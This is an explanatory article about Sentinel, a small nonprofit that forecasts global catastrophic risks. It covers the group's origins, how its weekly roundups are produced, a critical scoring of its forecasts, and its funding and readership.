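# Sentinel: Nuño Sempere's global-risk foresight team, its weekly roundups and its accounts of its own work

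## What Sentinel is and why it was founded

Sentinel is a small US nonprofit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe. Each week its forecasters go through recent events, estimate how likely the worrying ones are to escalate, and publish the estimates in a free brief. The brief was first called Sentinel minutes and later became the Global Risks Weekly Roundup. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and programmer, started Sentinel in 2024, and Rai Sur, a software entrepreneur, joined as cofounder the same year.

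Sentinel studies global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI disaster. The worst of these are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. The team estimates global catastrophic risks through judgmental forecasting, in which people reason their way to a probability instead of taking it from a statistical model. The forecasters use open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is analysis of publicly available material such as news, social media and satellite images. Sentinel says on its newsletter's About page that software takes in millions of news items a week, large language models make a first selection, and the forecasters work through the items selected.

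Sempere planned Sentinel as two teams, of which only the foresight team has flourished. It reviews the week's events and estimates how they may escalate. The emergency response team, or reserve team, was to be a group of volunteers ready to act in a crisis. Sentinel wrote on its home page in September 2024 that if the forecasters raised an alarm, they would alert the responders first and then the public, and would keep forecasting while the responders acted.

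*Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) describes the staff as of November 2025. Sempere and Sur, who wrote it under their forum names, led the team. Sur had previously cofounded a cryptocurrency startup and worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models. They employed five part-time forecasters, apparently including Sempere. Lisa Murillo concentrated on biological and geopolitical risks, Tolga Bilge was also a policy researcher at the AI-risk nonprofit ControlAI, and Vidur Kapur also forecast for a hedge fund. All three were superforecasters, a title the company Good Judgment gives to its most accurate forecasters. Another forecaster, a geopolitics specialist, preferred to stay anonymous. The founders said about half the forecasters leaned left and half leaned right. Sentinel had registered as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, and the firm Impact Ops supported its operations.

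### From a newsletter to a watch team

Sempere was already writing about forecasting four years before Sentinel. *Whatever happened to forecasting?* (2020), the first issue of the Forecasting Newsletter, came out in April 2020 as a digest of forecasting platforms and of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The newsletter and Sentinel overlapped for about two years. In the June 2024 issue of *Forecasting newsletter* (2024), Sempere disclosed that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away Dustin Moskovitz's money, was funding the newsletter, and that this freed time for work he valued more, "like Sentinel".

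Sempere stopped writing the newsletter for a while and then restarted it. On 17 April 2026, he told readers in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (Sempere, 2026) that a related grant would not be renewed and that he was unsure whether to continue. At least one more issue followed, around May 2026, according to *Forecasting*, a page on the newsletter index Reletter.

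Sentinel's design came from ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, which Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had conceived after working on Epidemic Forecasting, a COVID-era project in which Sempere also took part. (Longtermism is the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) According to Sentinel's own history, they meant ALERT to be prestigious and well funded, but several attempts to form it failed. Sempere proposed a cheaper and more casual version.

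Sempere made the proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects post proposals, raise money and report progress. The founders later dated the first $10,000 from Manifund to March 2024, but the proposal was evidently made in the last weeks of 2023. In Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, Sempere links to a blog post of 7 November 2023, and one donor, Joel Becker, writes of projects to fund before 31 December. Becker, a friend of Sempere's, gave money but had doubts. He had not thought about whether Sempere was the right leader, suspected it would be hard to catch more emergencies while raising fewer false alarms, and was "seriously concerned" that the team might raise an alarm and nobody would respond.

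Leech also became a donor. The handoff was only partial. The old project pointed its volunteers to a new signup form rather than passing on its list, and most did not sign up. The word "longtermist" put some supporters off, so the acronym became plain "Alert", and then Kulveit insisted on a different name. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, left because he wanted decisions made democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly.

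### Samotsvety's record

Sempere recruited Sentinel's first forecasters from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he had cofounded. Samotsvety's reputation comes mostly from CSET-Foretell, a tournament set up by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later renamed INFER.

Forecasting tournaments usually keep score with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The score rewards calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen), and it also rewards a forecaster for venturing far from 50% when that turns out to be right. CSET-Foretell ranked teams by a relative version, which compares a forecaster with the other participants on the same questions. Zero is then an ordinary result and a more negative number is a better one. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* has the team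 first in both of the opening seasons:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The blogger Scott Alexander, whose praise Samotsvety displays on its front page, wrote that the team won by "an absolutely obscene margin", about twice as good as the runner-up. That ratio comes from an older version of the track record, in which Samotsvety gave the second team of 2021 a score of −1.039. On the current figures, the ratio is nearly four for 2021 and almost fifteen for 2020, which mainly shows that ratios are a poor way to read a scale with zero in the middle. These ratios compare the teams' leads over the crowd, not the size of their errors.

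The winning team was Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, and only Sempere is on Sentinel's staff. For the rest of the staff, individual scores on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, are better evidence of skill. Bilge and Kapur both did solidly better than the typical participant there. Bilge had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.164 against a median of 0.254, and Kapur had 0.276 against 0.372.

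In March 2022 Sempere noted on his blog, *Measure is unceasing*, that Yagudin and Leech had looked into Good Judgment's claims about superforecasters' lead over experts and found them "greatly exaggerated". When Saul Munn, who had reposted Sentinel's 2024 funding memo to the Effective Altruism Forum, called Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, "far and away" the best forecasting team in the world, Sempere replied that this seemed overstated. He wrote that the Swift Centre, Good Judgment and the professional forecasters at Metaculus were pretty good too, and that Samotsvety's advantage over them was focus.

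### The founding argument

*Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) gives the fullest statement of why Sentinel should exist. The founders hold that the most damaging events are often black swans, rare events that hardly anyone had conceived of beforehand. People who work on a catastrophe years ahead have to commit to a view of what it will look like and wait a long time to learn whether they were right, so much of their effort may go to the wrong threat.

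Sempere had reached this view partly by thinking about AI. He was confident that AI would matter a great deal but much less sure how, and he had come to think that forecasting works badly when nobody knows the right question to ask. In the first proposal he called the project "a bet on variance", because the more surprising the future turns out to be, the better general monitoring looks compared with the alternatives.

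The claim is stronger than Sentinel needs. The threats Sentinel (2024) said it was tracking included bird flu, solar flares, Russian nuclear bluffing and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, all of which people have worried about for years. But nobody knows years ahead when such a thing will start or what course it will take, and that is enough to justify keeping watch. Sempere has also become more willing to look far ahead. In the April 2026 newsletter he argued that forecasting 2040 in broad outline is easier than predicting the year in which AI matches humans, and that broad forecasts like this are already useful for decisions.

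The next claim is that good forecasters do best over weeks and months. Sempere's formative case was the Russian invasion of Ukraine, which he and Yagudin saw coming about two weeks ahead, by his account, and which earned them roughly $19,000 on prediction markets. A dated record on his blog shows that on 20 February 2022, four days before the invasion, he bought about $1,500 worth of "yes" shares, which moved the market's price from 38% to 50%. After another trader offered a large block at 45%, he and Yagudin bought $20,000 worth. They were right to think the price was too low, but it was already near even odds, and the US government had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. Sempere was troubled that they had made money but had not helped enough people to leave Ukraine or Russia, or affected the outcome.

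Questions like that one are also very different from questions about the events Sentinel cares about most. A forecaster who is good at telling a 40% chance from an 80% chance may not be good at telling one in a thousand from one in a hundred, and tournaments contain few questions that would show whether they are.

Sempere and Sur expect institutions to be slow. They argue that in quiet times officials can prepare only for scenarios that are respectable to discuss, and that the range of acceptable ideas widens in a crisis, but too late. Their main example is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group, mostly from the technology industry, that formed when COVID-19 vaccines reached California. Doses were scarce, yet pharmacies were throwing some away at the end of the day because it was nobody's job to tell people where the unused ones were. The volunteers telephoned pharmacies, collected what county health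 departments posted on social media, and published the results. Within days their information was more complete than what official channels offered. They later covered the whole country and worked with Google to spread the information, on a fraction of the budget of the state's own system, My Turn.

Sempere and Sur credit VaccinateCA with saving thousands of lives, though they show no calculation. It is good evidence that a small private group can beat a government at a neglected task, but not much evidence about early warning. The volunteers started about a year into the pandemic, when the emergency was already obvious, and they were distributing information about vaccines that large companies had made and governments had bought. The founders answer that the example is about institutions. They argue that if officials performed this badly on a problem they knew to be their top priority, there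 is no good reason to expect better of them when the stakes are higher.

Their remaining premise is that private people can act first, and that a few days' head start can save many lives. They also cite World Central Kitchen, a charity that served nearly four million meals in Puerto Rico after Hurricane María, and the Lübeck vaccine, a much more contentious example. Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor with a career in immunisation technology, developed a COVID-19 vaccine in his own laboratory in March 2020. He tried it on himself, then on family and employees. That September he asked the head of the Paul Ehrlich Institute, Germany's vaccine regulator, to approve a study, but faced legal action instead. He later organised a vaccination drive at an airport he owned, and the police broke it up.

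Stöcker had judged that double-blind trials would take too long, so nobody has the evidence to show how well the vaccine worked. Sempere and Sur concede that it may have been inferior and the legal action justified. On balance they think otherwise, but they note that sources on Stöcker's side are more numerous and easier to find. For Sentinel, the case is both an inspiration and a warning, because a private group that acts before institutions do also acts before anyone has checked its work. A list of inspiring examples will naturally leave out the groups that acted quickly and were wrong.

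### Slower and more theory-led approaches

Sentinel's founders define it partly by contrast with other organisations in its field. In their view, most projects in effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the field's money, reason top-down from a fixed model of the threat. In the 2025 post, rai and NunoSempere discuss four organisations by name.

Epoch and METR measure AI progress through trend lines and tests of what models can do. Sentinel's founders call this work immensely valuable if the trends hold and too brittle if they do not. Sentinel instead looks for particular events, such as reports on Reddit of people whose chatbot use has fed delusions, or new uses of autonomous drones. Sempere's own complaint that forecasting fails when nobody knows what to ask is the best argument for tracking trends, because someone who has followed a capability for years knows which questions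 are about to matter and can tell a strange news item from an expected one. Measured trends also give years of notice, and some defences take years to build. Two weeks' warning of a pandemic is far more useful to a country that already has a stockpile and a vaccine programme. Kulveit and Leech conceded in their original case for emergency teams, which the 2024 memo quotes, that sustained efforts long before a turning point might influence it best.

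The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods, polls experts, and publishes academic papers that take months or years. Sentinel's founders see this as a bet on a kind of influence that may be too slow when events move quickly, and they suggest they may also pick better forecasters. But readers have reason to trust a forecaster's number only because someone did the slow work of scoring forecasters against each other and against experts. The correction to Good Judgment's claims came from similarly patient checking.

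Sentinel's disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI may develop, is about the value of theory. Sentinel's founders argue that a scenario with many conditional steps is very likely to miss something, such as a public backlash over water use that slows AI down, much as public fear stopped nuclear power in Germany, or AI that matters earlier than expected through drones instead of language models. They are right about the arithmetic, since ten steps at 80% each have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. But a scenario can be useful without coming true as a whole, because working through one shows which developments would be dangerous together and what their first signs would look like. This matters most for dangers that leave little public trace, such as a failure inside an AI company or a pathogen being built in a private laboratory. A team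 that works from open sources may not detect these until late, so theory is one of the few guides to where to look. Lifland, who won the CSET-Foretell seasons alongside Sempere, went on to help write the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, so forecasters with the same tournament record have taken opposite sides.

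## The weekly roundups and the accuracy of their forecasts

### How an issue is made

Sentinel's software takes in far more than five part-time forecasters could read. rai and NunoSempere describe a general news reader, whose code the team has published as "eye of sauron", and separate tools for Twitter and Reddit. Twitter needed its own tool because the useful material there comes from many small accounts. The Reddit monitor was new in late 2025. The founders want it to follow about 100,000 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, for early signs of AI incidents, new pathogens or social unrest. A single shallow pass would cost around $50,000, at about 50 cents per subreddit, which is a hundred times Sentinel's monthly spending on language models at the time. They have found that a cheap model can do the first reading and pass only the promising items to an expensive one.

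This first sort is the hardest part of the process to check. If a model wrongly discards an item, no forecaster sees it or makes a forecast about it, so the mistake never shows up in forecast scores. The roundup does link to some of the intermediate material, on public pages with the output of the Twitter and Reddit monitors, including a Reddit page on AI threats.

The forecasters discuss what is left and publish their probabilities in the form "20% (5% to 40%)". The first number pools their answers, and the range in brackets runs from the lowest individual answer to the highest. The range often matters as much as the pooled figure, because it shows how much the forecasters disagree. On 19 January 2026, Sentinel (2026) put the chance that Iran's regime would fall before March at 8.6%, but individual answers ran from 2% to 49%.

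Each issue also carries an overall risk label. In 2024 this was a phrase, "Risk: Low", and later it was a coloured symbol in the headline. Green means that the forecasters Sentinel employs see no signals of incoming catastrophic risks over the short term. Yellow presumably means that they do see such signals, though Sentinel's posts don't explain it. The colour does not depend only on the week's worst news. Sentinel (2026) changed it from yellow to green on 18 May 2026, in the issue that reported the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency over Ebola.

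By autumn the label was yellow again, and it stayed so in all nine issues from 7 September to 2 November. AI had also moved to the top of the executive summary. In the last of those issues, #44/2026, Sentinel (2026) led with cyberattacks, including a record theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

### Issue #16/2026

Issue #16/2026, which Sempere (2026) published in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* on 20 April, is a fair example of the format. Most of it is a news digest arranged by region and subject, with forecasts on perhaps half a dozen topics. Much of the issue covers the war between the United States and Iran. The US had seized an Iranian cargo ship while blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war.

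The forecasters gave a 20% chance that hostilities would still be going on at the US midterm elections on 3 November. They wrote, in two sentences, that the Trump administration wanted to move on but that Middle East conflicts that have lasted this long tend to drag on. They gave a 55% chance of more than a month of free shipping through Hormuz by the same date, not counting passage through an Iranian "toll booth". A reader can follow these arguments and disagree with them, but the forecasters did not explain why the first figure was 20% rather than 35%.

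Some of the forecasts are conditional. Just after Virginia joined a compact of states that promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, the forecasters gave the compact a 12.5% chance of reaching the necessary 270 electors by November 2028. They put the risk of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% if the compact reached 270 and survived, and at 1.6% otherwise. Sempere disclosed that one forecaster put the risk at 7% in the first case and 2.5% in the second, so that person accounts for much of the small difference between the pooled figures.

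The issue's main AI news was that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Claude Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor on most benchmarks but did very slightly worse on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, so one forecaster hoped it would not advance AI-assisted hacking much. The Bank of England was testing AI risks to the financial system, German banks were examining the risks from Mythos, and OpenAI was giving selected users access to its own cybersecurity model.

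The forecasters gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. Their precedents were Mydoom, Klez and Sobig, email worms from the early 2000s. Three such events in about 25 years is a rate of 12% a year. The forecast is close to that historical rate, so the forecasters either added little for the new models or gave the old worms little weight. Damage estimates for such attacks are very rough, which may make the question hard to settle. The Binance theft, at $6.3 billion, was well short of the threshold.

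The forecasters also estimated how bad the damage might be in an extreme case. Sempere gives their "aggregate 95th percentile" as $78 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $300 billion and "a median of $100B". These figures make sense if each forecaster named an amount that the damage had a 5% chance of exceeding, and $100 billion was the median, or middle, answer. It cannot be the median of the damage itself, because it is higher than the 95th percentile. The $78 billion was probably the geometric mean of the answers, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so that one very large answer raises it less than it would an ordinary average. The ordinary average of five answers with that range and median would be at least $104 billion. Answers of $10 billion, $100 billion, $100 billion, $100 billion and $300 billion, for instance, have a geometric mean of about $79 billion.

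The most sweeping claim in the issue has no probability attached, so later scoring of the forecasts will not include it, though it may turn out to be the most important item of the week. President Zelensky had said that Ukrainian robots captured a Russian position without soldiers. Sempere wrote that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first time anyone had taken ground without infantry, and he expected the ability to spread to more states and perhaps to non-state groups.

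### AI forecasts that have since come due

A week earlier, in issue #15, the forecasters had estimated when an open-source AI would match Mythos, giving an average date of 15 December 2026 and a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. On 5 October, Sentinel reported in its headline that an open model had reached Mythos's level at hacking. If that counts, the average was about ten weeks too late, which is good for a forecast made six months ahead. But the question was about Mythos's capabilities in general, and the date could easily fall within a two-year range.

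In December 2025, Sentinel's forecasters estimated a 44% chance that a major AI lab would go public in 2026, with individual estimates from 39% to 50%. Anthropic went public in November 2026. In July 2025, they estimated a 68% chance that a case against Anthropic over pirated books would go to a jury trial. The two sides instead settled for $1.5 billion, the same amount the forecasters had asked about in a follow-up question on damages.

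Other AI questions may never have a public answer. In August 2025 the forecasters gave Meta an 8% chance of having the most capable general-purpose AI "internally" at the end of the year. Outsiders cannot compare companies' unreleased models, so nobody can properly score this forecast.

### Scoring three forecasts from one issue

The Brier score turns results like these into a number. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is

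$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time earns exactly 0.25.

Three forecasts in issue #16 came due on 3 November 2026. Price, Magdy and Becatoros (2026) reported in *US strikes Iranian targets in the Strait of Hormuz, official says* that the US had struck Iranian targets on the eve of the vote and was still running its naval blockade, so hostilities were continuing. CBS News (2026) reported in *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* that the Democrats had won the Senate.

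Only the Hormuz outcome is in doubt. Tan (2026), in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, counted a dozen commodity vessels crossing on a September weekend, though tankers were also crossing with their transponders off. In mid-November ship traffic was still about 65% below its pre-war level, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*. A month of free passage would have had to fall in the summer, between late May, when Trump was talking of an imminent deal, and the September slump. That seems unlikely, so the table lists the outcome as a "no".

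| Event by or on 3 November 2026 | Forecast (range) | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Iran hostilities continuing | 20% (5% to 40%) | Yes | 0.640 |
| More than a month of free shipping through Hormuz | 55% (45% to 64%) | Apparently not | 0.303 |
| Democrats take the Senate | 41% (10% to 63%) | Yes | 0.348 |

The average is 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. If the free month in Hormuz did happen, the average falls only to 0.40.

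But three questions are too few to judge skill. A forecaster whose probabilities were all correct would still expect to score about 0.22 on these questions, because the outcomes were uncertain. All three then had the less likely outcome. If the probabilities were correct and the questions were independent, that would happen about 4% of the time, but the questions were related. A war that drags on is likely to keep the strait closed, and Price and colleagues describe the unpopular war and the price of gasoline as a weakness for the Republicans. One mistake, about how long the war would last, may therefore have worsened the forecasts on up to three questions.

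The forecasters would look more accurate with a different choice of questions. On 23 February 2026, they gave a 66% chance of a US strike on Iran by the end of March and a 38% chance of one by 8 March. The war began within about a week, which settled both questions. The squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.12 for the first forecast and 0.38 for the second.

Sentinel's mpox forecast of 2024 is a single case too, this time a success. Apparently in early August, when the virus had spread to four more African countries, Sentinel asked whether the World Health Organization would declare the outbreak an international emergency within 12 months. The declaration came on 14 August. The team was watching the outbreak at the right time, which is a large part of its job. But the text of its home page gives no probability for the question, and the score depends on that probability. The squared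 gap would be 0.01 for an answer of 90% and 0.36 for an answer of 40%. The 12-month window also made "yes" a fairly safe answer, since the outbreak was already crossing borders.

### The overall score of 0.1777

In November 2025 rai and NunoSempere reported a Brier score of 0.1777 for Sentinel's forecasts, apparently the latest score the team has published. This is better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question, but 0.25 is easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely. If, say, 23% of them happened, answering 23% to every question would score 0.177, slightly better than Sentinel.

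A base rate of 23% is quite plausible for a team that asks mostly about dramatic events. The six unconditional probabilities that the forecasters gave in issue #16 average 24%. How good Sentinel's score is depends on the base rate. If 40% of the events happened, the best constant answer would score 0.24, and 0.1777 would mean that the forecasters were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If only 10% happened, the best constant answer would score 0.09, and Sentinel's score would be poor. The founders give neither the base rate nor the number of questions in the text of their post.

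They concede part of the problem, writing that it is unclear what to compare the score with because they do not select questions for difficulty. They suggest Metaculus's score on AI questions or the scores of individual Samotsvety forecasters. Neither comparison would be very informative, because those forecasters answered different questions. Bilge and Kapur's Good Judgment Open scores don't help either, because that site adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.

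The founders also published a calibration chart. If events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, readers can take the team's numbers at face value, which is useful in a risk brief. But the imaginary forecaster who always says 23% would also be perfectly calibrated, and would never warn readers that one event was more likely than another.

Calibration is hardest to check for the rare disasters that Sentinel exists to catch. If 100 events each have a 1.6% chance, one or two should happen. The count could easily be the same if the true chance were 0.8% or 3%, so a team would need many hundreds of such forecasts to tell whether its small probabilities were off by a factor of two.

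A fair test would compare Sentinel with other forecasters on the same questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) made a similar comparison for AI, scoring language models against human forecasters on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models seemed to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Outsiders could test Sentinel in a similar way, because its roundups are public and dated. The roundups contain about six forecasts a week, or some 300 a year, and many can be compared with a prediction market's price from the same day. In January 2026, some market traders told Sentinel that its 43% chance of the Iranian regime falling by the end of the year was too high, and Sentinel passed the criticism on to its readers.

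Sentinel is fairly open about its misses. In August 2025 it reminded readers that it had estimated a 44% chance of a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, which did not happen, and it cut its estimate for the next 30 days to 17%. In April 2026 it corrected its published median date for superintelligence from 2039 to 2031.

Anyone scoring the roundups would find errors that nobody seems to have corrected. On 16 February 2026 the forecasters gave a 69% chance of a US strike on Iran before April but only a 48% chance of one before July, although any strike before April is also a strike before July. The newsletter for issue #15 gives a 48% chance of fewer than 30 Israeli airstrikes in part of Lebanon in June, while the summary of the podcast version gives 65%.

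## What the fundraising pages report about money, reach and usefulness

A risk brief is supposed to be useful as well as accurate, and forecast scores measure only accuracy. The best public evidence of Sentinel's usefulness comes from its fundraising pages, where the founders reported their spending, output and readership, and donors explained why they gave. Nearly everyone who wrote there was asking for money or giving it, so the praise needs some discounting.

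### Money raised

Sempere used the first $10,000 from Manifund, in March 2024, to assemble a forecasting team and about five volunteers for emergencies. Later that year he reported on Manifund that the project had four forecasters (including himself), the beginnings of an emergency team, a website, weekly public minutes and a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that handles a new project's money). He also counted an article on foresight methods, written with Cooke, as a good result.

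Sempere was much less sure about growing. The project could continue at its current spending, and another $5,000 or $10,000 would make little difference, but he thought that $100,000 to $5 million would let him do something more ambitious. Still, he leaned towards a small project that could last more or less forever over a larger one that "lives or dies by [large funder]'s word", and he asked readers whether this was sensible. He was hardly paying himself and wondered whether that was a mistake. He was also putting off applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, partly because he found the form "baroque".

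Early money from peers had helped him in ways that had little to do with the amount. Writing the proposal had brought interested people together, and gifts from people he respected had made him more excited about the work. He also took those gifts as a hard-to-fake sign of promise.

By July 2024 the project had received $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn. The founders put it towards incorporating in the US and paying the forecasters. The Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) then listed $131,000 for Sentinel, the largest sum from a named source in Sentinel's public record. The Fund had awarded $10,000 of this in advance, which may be its share of the July money.

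Almost all of the $131,000 came from the Fund's main panel of six evaluators, one of whom was Scott Alexander. The Fund also works out what an average of all twelve evaluators would give, which added only $1,000 for Sentinel. Its process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator, so the grant is good evidence that someone on the panel was keen on Sentinel but weak evidence that the evaluators agreed.

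Smaller donors gave through the Manifund campaign "Fund Sentinel for Q1-2025", which opened in September 2024. Longterm Wiki, a database whose record was checked against Manifund's page in 2026, puts the total at $42,384. Sempere's account on Manifund lists 19 of the gifts, which add up to $17,940. The largest was $10,000 and the median was $150. Petar Buyukliev gave because he had lost a bet with Sur about the US elections.

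In 2025 Sempere applied in *Forecasting global disasters* for up to $1 million from ACX Grants, the grant programme of Alexander's blog, and set a public goal of $1.5 million. He received $50,000 from the programme and $705 from other donors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme funded 42 of 654 applicants, though Sempere was also one of its evaluators for forecasting. Because of this conflict of interest, an outside funder helped cover the grant.

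Sempere also wrote in the application that, without the grant, he would keep working until the end of the year and try the FLF (presumably the Future of Life Foundation), which seemed somewhat likely to help, or Open Philanthropy, whose process he compared to pulling a tooth. If both failed, Sentinel would try to support itself through subscriptions or services to hedge funds, and if that failed too, it would shut down or shrink greatly. When a reader later suggested trading on prediction markets, Sempere replied that doing it well would take too much of his time, though he had considered it in case Sentinel failed.

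In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere reported that Sentinel had about $700,000, against a budget of roughly $1.6 million, and was spending about $300,000 a year. Gifts with a known source total about $320,000. If Sentinel spent $300,000 over the previous year, it must have raised close to $1 million, roughly two thirds of it from donors the founders have not named. Readers therefore cannot tell how far Sentinel depends on one or two large funders, which worried Sempere in 2024.

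The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not seem to have supported Sentinel again, since its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list Sentinel as a grantee. The announcement does list a charity called Sentinel Research, but only as the recipient of $100,000 on behalf of another project, the Open Memetics Institute. Donors gave roughly another $2,800 on Manifund around the turn of 2026, and Sentinel appears to have announced no larger funding since. It may not have needed any, because $700,000 would last until early 2028 at the 2025 rate of spending.

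### Budgets and results

In the 2024 memo, Sempere and Sur offered donors three annual budgets. The table compares the memo's plans for forecasting, software and distribution with what the founders reported a year later.

| | Yearly total | Forecasting | Software | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base plan | $345,800 | 5 people, $50,000 | More news sources, and official data feeds instead of scraping | Weekly reports, no marketing money |
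| Mid plan | $544,700 | 6 people, $110,000 | As in Base | Graphics, podcasts and $25,000 for marketing |
| High plan | $851,500 | 7 people, $150,000 | $85,000 for engineering, including new OSINT work on early signs of catastrophe | $35,000 for marketing |
| Reported, November 2025 | About $300,000 | 5 people part-time, about $85,000 | Twitter monitor, first Reddit monitoring, and a junior developer at $3,000 a month | Weekly reports, a podcast and a much larger readership |

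(The High total seems to contain a slip. Its items, with the 30% that the founders added to every plan for taxes and overhead, come to $864,500.)

Outside emergency response, which the founders had cut back, Sentinel delivered most of the Base plan and some of the more expensive plans for less than the Base price. This was possible partly because the forecasters worked below market rates. The forecasters also published analyses beyond the weekly brief, on Israel's strike on Iran, a possible clash between the US president and the Supreme Court, and the addictive potential of AI companions. The founders gave early demonstrations of wargames run with AI. Sur spent a month setting up the podcast, which seemed worthwhile to the founders although editing was expensive.

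These are all things that Sentinel made, but the founders reported no figures on whether the tools made it better at early warning. For instance, they could have listed the threats that the Twitter monitor found before the ordinary news did, and how many days earlier it found each one.

Software had become a much larger part of the plan. In 2024 only the High plan had an engineering budget. A year later the founders wanted three full-time engineers at $360,000 a year and $50,000 for access to language models. They hoped to translate Chinese military news automatically, search social media for clusters of unusual symptoms, and build live maps for crises. In the ACX application Sempere wrote that Sentinel had moved towards foresight and automated tools "essentially due to funder apetite".

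There are good reasons for the move besides donors' preferences. The founders say the forecasters are willing to spend less time searching and more time deciding what the software should look for. They also expect AI to make dangers more frequent and faster-moving, leaving less time to read by hand. But Sempere gave funders' preferences as the main reason, and funders who like software may not know whether it is what the forecasters most need. Donors have little information to help them choose between another engineer and more of the forecasters' time. The founders wrote that they had not yet reached diminishing returns on the forecasters' time, and proposed raising spending on it from about $85,000 to $264,000 a year. They also wanted about $2,000 a month for outside experts on subjects such as the Chinese military and biosecurity.

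### Readers and paying subscribers

In 2024 Sentinel called the weekly minutes a by-product, provided "as is", rather than the team's purpose. By November 2025 the founders were relying on the brief and on Twitter to build a reputation they could use in a crisis. They wanted to publish work good enough that well-connected people would pass it on, and took as their model Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with an influential website. They did not plan to lobby in Washington or San Francisco, because they thought enough people were already doing so there.

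The newsletter grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later, which the founders give as a 7.1-fold increase. However, the memo of November 2024 already claimed "over 600 subscribers". The difference may come from cancellations or from counting another mailing list. Growth from 600 would be about 6.6-fold, which is still fast for a newsletter about pandemics and wars with almost no marketing budget.

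The Twitter account has 21,900 followers but a smaller reach than that number suggests. The founders reported 1,000 to 30,000 views a week, and more when they detected something alarming. That range is equivalent to between one view for every 22 followers and about 1.4 views per follower. A large following that mostly does not see its posts is of limited help to a team that hopes to raise an alarm quickly, although an urgent post would probably travel further.

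Sentinel also had 39 paying subscribers, who gave a total of $26,100 a year, or about $670 each. They made up 1% of all subscribers, and their payments covered about 9% of Sentinel's yearly spending. Covering $300,000 a year at the same average would take almost 450 paying subscribers, so subscriptions were far from being the fallback that Sempere described in the ACX application.

The founders see these payments as proof of "genuine value to readers", since nothing is behind a paywall. Payments are better evidence than praise because they cost readers money. But some subscribers may be paying for information they use, while others may want to support a charity whose mission they like, and the total doesn't show how many belong to each group. The high average also reflects a choice about price. In November 2024, when Austin Chen of Manifund suggested a paid tier without a paywall, Sur replied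 that he would like to ask for $60 a month, or $720 a year, to get a clearer signal from the people willing to pay most.

Munn said in 2024 that he would pay at least $5 a week and expected many people in effective altruism to pay five to ten times as much. A year later, the 39 subscribers paid about $13 a week on average. A few readers evidently value the roundup highly, but far fewer than Munn expected.

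### Readers' testimony

Many readers praise the roundup as a source of news. Munn called it almost his only news source. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, wrote on Manifund that it had become his main source of news on subjects other than AI. Pablo Villalobos thought that anyone willing to pay for something like *The Economist* should consider supporting it. Teun van der Weij, a reader from the beginning, called it the best source of news in the world. The founders told donors that some readers had stopped following any other news.

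People do not usually give up their other sources for one they distrust, so this is evidence that the roundup saves time and that its selection seems sensible to readers. It is much weaker evidence that the selection is right, because someone who reads nothing else would struggle to notice an important story that Sentinel's software discarded.

The donor JS Denain, who read the minutes every week, wrote in late 2024 that so far he had valued them only for the interesting things he learned, and that they had not changed his decisions. He expected this to change in an emergency. If bird flu became bad enough for him to act, he thought he would probably hear of it earlier through Sentinel. He described his gift largely as a vote of confidence in Sempere, but criticised some of the team, including Bilge, whose comments about AI on Twitter he mostly disliked. Chen thanked him and said such direct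 public feedback is rare.

Denain's experience does not count heavily against Sentinel, because a warning service should be most valuable in a few very bad weeks and he was writing after less than a year of roundups. But a service that never helped anybody could be defended the same way, so it is reasonable to look for smaller effects, such as a postponed trip, a box of masks bought early or a changed paragraph in a policy paper. None of the donors or commenters on these appeals mentions an effect of this kind.

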